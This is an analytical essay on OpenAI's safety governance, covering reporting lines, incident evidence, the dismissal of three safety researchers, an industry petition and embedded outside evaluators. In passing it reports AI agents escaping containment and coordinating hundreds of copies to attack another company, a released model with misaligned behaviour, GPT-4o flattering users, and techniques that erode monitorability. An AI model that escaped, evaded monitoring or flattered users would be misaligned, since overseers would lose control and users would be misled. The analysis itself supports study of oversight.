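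Obsolete argues that the incidents probably happened partly because OpenAI had fallen behind Anthropic, and also blames the constant turnover of safety leaders. Competition is a serious alternative to explanations based on who managed the safety teams. A company that is losing customers may take more risks whoever manages its testers. It may also reorganise its testers to save time, in which case competition would have caused both the merger and the incidents, and the merger might not have caused any of the incidents.

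### Weighing the cases

Both the serious incidents and the models capable of causing them came after March 2026. In April 2025 GPT-4o could flatter a user into a bad decision, but it could not have organised hundreds of copies of itself to break into another company, as the agents in the July attack could. If Heidecke had kept reporting to Altman, OpenAI would still have been training much more capable agents in systems that could not contain them. A simple count of failures before and after the memo therefore reflects the change in models as much as the change in reporting lines.

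The pauses are just as hard to interpret, because almost any company would pause after such an attack. In an example with invented numbers, a company with influential safety staff would pause 95% of the time, and one that mostly ignores them would pause 80% of the time. Someone undecided about OpenAI should then raise their confidence that its safety staff have influence from 50% to 95/(95 + 80), or about 54%.

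Holding back a finished model before it has hurt anyone would be stronger evidence that safety staff have influence. If OpenAI would hold back 30% of doubtful models when safety staff were influential and 10% when they were ignored, the same person should go from 50% to 75% confident that the staff are influential, since 30/(30 + 10) is 75%.

The closest example of safety concerns stopping a model is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI held back because it had failed the company's safety tests. Jain, three steps below Altman by the usual count, explained the decision in public. This is the best evidence that safety staff inside research can still affect a launch, and it counts against the prediction that their managers would quietly talk them out of objecting. But the decision came at about the time of the September pause, when journalists and politicians were watching closely, so even a company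 with weak safety staff might have held the model back. If the chance of that was 20% rather than 10%, the estimated probability that safety staff can still affect a launch falls from 75% to 60%.

Launch delays did not begin with the merger. Kolter testified in May 2026 that the board's committee had twice formally requested a delay. Those requests must have concerned earlier models, and one or both may date from Heidecke's time under Altman. Nobody can use them to compare the two periods without knowing which models they concerned and whether the company complied.

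A few observations favour one view over another. The GPT-4o update is evidence against the view that a separate reporting line to Altman was enough, because OpenAI released it while the safety teams probably had one. The Hugging Face incident supports the claim that dangerous habits appear in training and are easier to fix there. It doesn't support the further claim that safety staff are likely to catch such habits if they report to the head of research, because they already reported there when the incident happened.

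The decision-rights view fits these events somewhat better than the other two. In April 2025 and again in May 2026, someone at OpenAI noticed a problem, but no rule required anyone to stop. GPT-4o's testers had no test for their concern that could have blocked the release, and the team that saw the agents' messages apparently had no duty to report them to the people running the tests. OpenAI responded mostly with new rules of this kind, which it made without changing anyone's manager. Such rules also need working equipment, as the September failure showed.

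These cases give critics of the merger only weak evidence, but the critics could still be right, because OpenAI's public accounts would not include an objection that a research manager had quietly settled. The launch of GPT-5.6 is the obvious place to look for such an objection, because OpenAI knew about the misaligned behaviour and released the model in the week its head of Safety Systems said he was leaving.

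## Whether safety staff could disagree and consult outsiders

Safety staff at OpenAI can write to the board's Safety and Security Committee, and some of them talk to outside evaluators as part of their work. If they take an objection to either, a research manager can't settle it quietly. On 1 October 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety employees, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information. The three replied that they had been doing their jobs, and that their former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

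### What the three worked on

Korbak studied monitorability, meaning how far people can rely on a model's written reasoning to monitor it. He was also METR's technical contact during its investigation of the Hugging Face incident. Balesni, a founding member of Apollo Research, worked on tests for misalignment and helped with OpenAI's own investigation of the incident. He was also trying to get AI companies to commit to keeping their models monitorable. Wang had led a team at the UK's AI Security Institute and co-led OpenAI's programme on safety cases, according to the letter that Korbak and colleagues published on 8 October. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, describes her as a programme manager.

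Korbak and Balesni's jobs required regular contact with people outside the company, so a rule about what staff may tell outsiders affected them far more than it would affect most engineers. Even if OpenAI had become stricter about confidentiality for good reasons, safety staff would still have been among the first to get into trouble.

It is unclear who managed the three employees. They mention Balesni's "reporting line" without naming anyone in it. Korbak wrote on X that he learned of his dismissal in a meeting with "OpenAI's head of safety". He probably meant Jain, since a spokesperson had called her that in a statement to The Next Web in August, but he might have meant Glaese. The three called themselves "safety and alignment employees", and Glaese was responsible for both fields, so they probably all worked somewhere below her.

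In September, OpenAI proposed safety cases for its largest training runs and promised outsiders more access. By early October, it had dismissed a leader of the safety case programme and the researcher who had dealt with METR. Whatever its reasons, OpenAI lost people who were useful for this work.

### The two accounts

OpenAI said on 1 October that the three safety researchers it fired had mishandled information "outside established company procedures", and later told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct. On 9 October, the day after the researchers published their letter, the company wrote that "a thorough investigation" had found breaches of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). It called the matter a breach of trust and said the firings "were not about safety concerns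 or speaking out" (Chan, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, Associated Press, 2026).

OpenAI has not said publicly which of the three did what. The more specific allegations come from the researchers themselves, who described what the company or others had told them. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) quotes several of their posts.

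| Subject | OpenAI's position | The researchers' answer | What is still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak's contact with METR | By his account, OpenAI gave this as the reason, without details and only verbally | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow the policies of the time | What he told METR, and which rule it broke |
| Balesni's contact with safety organisations | By his account, OpenAI said he spoke to them too much and implied he had leaked intellectual property | He never shared the company's intellectual property, removed sensitive details from materials and checked with his managers | Whether anyone approved the specific materials he shared |
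| An executive's email | By Wang's account, OpenAI dismissed her for accessing it | She had been given access for recruiting, asked IT to remove it, and reported opening a sensitive email by accident within minutes | Whether OpenAI accepts that it was an accident |
| An article in The Information about Astra | No public accusation against the three | They were not the source and do not know who was | Who the source was |
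| A board-level memo | No public accusation | They had heard rumours that they shared it, but OpenAI never asked them about it | What the memo was, and whether it played any part |
| The motive | Repeated breaches of policy, some of them unrelated to work with an outside evaluator | Balesni called the firing "pretextual" | Whether OpenAI has treated similar breaches by other staff the same way |

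The researchers deny leaking the story that The Information published on 1 September about a technique that might make models harder to monitor, and their argument is fairly good. They wrote that the article had undermined their own attempts to agree on limits for such models with other companies, so they had no reason to leak it.

The accounts of contact with outsiders differ less than they seem to. Balesni does not deny sharing materials, and Korbak certainly talked to METR, but both deny that this broke the rules. OpenAI says its policies were clear, but the three wrote that the Hugging Face investigation was unprecedented and that the company was working out its policies as it went along. Someone with access to the messages and dated copies of the policies could probably settle much of this quickly.

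Both sides could also be telling the truth. The three refer repeatedly to the "norms" of the time, and a workplace's norms often differ from its written policies. Suppose a policy requires a manager's written approval before anyone sends a document outside the company, but for months everyone has relied on a quick conversation instead. A researcher who does the same has broken a clear policy while following the norm. OpenAI would be entitled to enforce the policy, but it would be harsh to dismiss people for breaking it without first warning everyone that it would now be enforced.

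Wang's case differs because her explanation of the email doesn't involve outside researchers. If her account is complete, dismissal seems a severe punishment for an IT department's failure to remove her access. OpenAI may know more than she has said. It told NPR that the three had violated its policies more than once.

OpenAI also had legitimate secrets to protect. Records of the Hugging Face incident would have shown how agents escaped and which weaknesses they used, which might help an attacker. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) relayed early reports that some material might have gone to an outside AI safety organisation. Even a trustworthy recipient can be hacked, so a company would want to know exactly what the recipient had received.

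OpenAI's refusal to give details in public is only weak evidence that it had no good reason for the dismissal. Employers seldom discuss dismissals, partly because they may have to defend them in court. But if Korbak is right, OpenAI didn't give him any details in private either, which this explains less well.

### Who decided

No public evidence shows that Chen, Pachocki or Glaese ordered the dismissals. The head of safety told Korbak he was dismissed, but managers often deliver decisions made by lawyers, investigators or more senior executives. On 7 October an unnamed research leader defended the company's conduct in a memo to staff, writing, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." Safety was part of research by then, so a research leader would probably have written to staff regardless of who made the decision.

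If the three broke confidentiality rules that apply to everyone at OpenAI, we can learn very little from their dismissal about the March and July reorganisations. Even if Heidecke had reported directly to Altman, Heidecke could have called Korbak into the same meeting. The Basel Committee's rule about board approval would not have helped the three, because it protects the head of the risk department and none of them ran a department.

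In April 2024, long before the merger, OpenAI also fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher on Superalignment, over an alleged leak. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that June that he had sent a document about safety to three outside researchers for comment, after removing what he thought was sensitive. His account closely resembles Balesni's, which suggests that disputes over what safety staff may share are an old problem at OpenAI that Chen's control of safety didn't cause.

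The dismissals would be much better evidence about independence if OpenAI had overlooked similar breaches elsewhere, for example by only warning an engineer who sent technical details to a business partner without approval. It would also matter whether the people who decided on the dismissals were the people whose models Korbak and Balesni had criticised, but there is no public information on either point.

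### Three recommendations

Korbak and colleagues addressed their letter to the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), the Safety Advisory Group and a body called the Mission Advisory Council. They did not ask for their jobs back. They made three recommendations:

1. OpenAI should keep its promise to embed outside safety auditors, with the continuing, employee-like access that Altman had offered on 12 September. It should not use the dismissals as an excuse to stop working with METR or to narrow what auditors can see.
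2. OpenAI should preserve the monitorability of its most advanced models. While companies rely on monitoring for safety, they should not go ahead with developments that make it harder.
3. OpenAI should publicly reaffirm that staff may raise concerns inside and outside the company. It should also set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

The research leader's memo of 7 October said that the company "strongly" agreed with these recommendations, and OpenAI repeated its agreement in public two days later. The three had quoted Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had called monitorability "fragile and unfortunately trending in a negative direction". It is therefore hard to believe that OpenAI fired them simply for holding a view that he had expressed in public.

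But a company could share Balesni's worry and still dislike commitments that limit what it can do, so OpenAI's agreement with him doesn't rule out the motive he suspects. Suppose a new design makes a model 20% cheaper to run but makes its reasoning unreadable. Under the second recommendation, OpenAI would have to give up that saving until it had another way to keep the model safe. Balesni was working on commitments of this kind and said he had discussed them with board members and senior executives.

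The SSC does not seem to have replied publicly by early December, though it may have replied privately or looked into the dismissals without announcing it. It is unclear whether OpenAI would count dismissing safety staff as a safety decision that the committee may review. People who think decision rights protect independence would see this as a gap, because the committee depends on what employees tell it and so has good reason to ask why three of them had to leave.

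### Fear among the remaining staff

The three claimed that the suddenness of the dismissals, the publicity and the rumours were discouraging colleagues from speaking. Wang put it most strongly, writing that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next, without being told why".

This claim is hard to check. The three had an interest in making it, and employees who are afraid to speak are unlikely to tell a journalist so. Barak criticised OpenAI's culture while he still worked there, but that was in August, before the dismissals. Robinson published his essay two days after the news of the dismissals, but he was resigning.

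The fear would be reasonable even if OpenAI was right about all three. Suppose a researcher has ten documents that would help an outside assessor, and the rules forbid her to share one of them. If she knows which one, she can send the other nine. But if she can't tell, each document has a one in ten chance of being the forbidden one, and with a base salary of perhaps $400,000 and her equity at stake, she may well send nothing. The assessor then loses nine documents that OpenAI was willing to share, even though nobody overruled her or forbade her to speak.

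She could become just as cautious inside the company. If a disagreement with her manager might later look like part of a "pattern of misconduct", it is safer for her to drop it. Such caution would weaken every arrangement people have proposed for OpenAI, since each depends on somebody objecting.

California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, offers her some protection. It forbids companies from punishing certain safety staff for reporting a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a manager. It does not seem to cover someone who takes the same concern to a private evaluator such as METR. Clear company rules would matter most in those cases, so the request for them is probably the most useful part of the letter. OpenAI could grant the request without admitting that it had treated anyone unfairly.

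### The petition

The best-known evidence that OpenAI tolerates open discussion is *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a petition that employees of several AI companies published in July, after the Hugging Face attack. They warned that automated AI research might make progress too fast for people to understand or control, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to deliberately slow that progress. According to Korbak and colleagues, 394 of the 1,171 signatures, about a third, came from OpenAI employees. Wang had coined the term "pacing", which OpenAI itself was using by August.

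Leo Gao, one of the signers from OpenAI, wrote in a personal comment that the world was "locked in a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion". Micah Carroll, another OpenAI signer, who works on misalignment preparedness, worried that efforts to reduce the risks might not keep up with the models. OpenAI let them publish these comments under their own names, so it did not punish all talk of danger.

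But the petition is weak evidence that OpenAI tolerated dissent. Chen, the chief research officer, and Pachocki, the chief scientist, signed it. OpenAI's official account also supported it, as reported in Huxiu's *AI行业超千人联名请愿，请求美国政府建立AI发展速度调控机制* (2026), so employees who signed were agreeing with the company and its research leaders. Signing was probably braver at Meta, where the chief scientist of its AI division signed even though Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, published his opposition the same day.

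The petition also contained no request directed only at OpenAI. Its signers stressed that competition makes it hard for any company to slow down by itself. An employee can comfortably sign that statement and still hesitate to say that next week's launch should be delayed. The signatures date from July, so they can't show how free staff have felt to speak since October.

### Outside evaluators since the dismissals

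OpenAI's treatment of METR is stronger evidence in the company's favour. The three feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its relationship with METR, but in November it chose METR as one of its four embedded assessors. Another was Apollo Research, which Balesni had helped to found. The choice of METR makes it unlikely that OpenAI's main aim in October was to keep METR out.

The researchers' other fear, that assessors would get much narrower access, proved more accurate, since the pilot offers less than Altman had promised. Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI had presented the pilot as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord, without mentioning Altman's September pledge. He feared that the company was retreating from that pledge but hoped the pilot would be a step towards it. There is no evidence that the dismissals led to the narrower terms, which OpenAI might have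 chosen anyway to protect its secrets.

OpenAI's published protocols for the pilot cover discussions between assessors and employees, so a researcher in Korbak's position would now have some written terms to follow. OpenAI does not seem to have published similar rules for work like Balesni's, in which a safety researcher negotiates with people at rival companies and must decide, often mid-conversation, how much to tell them.
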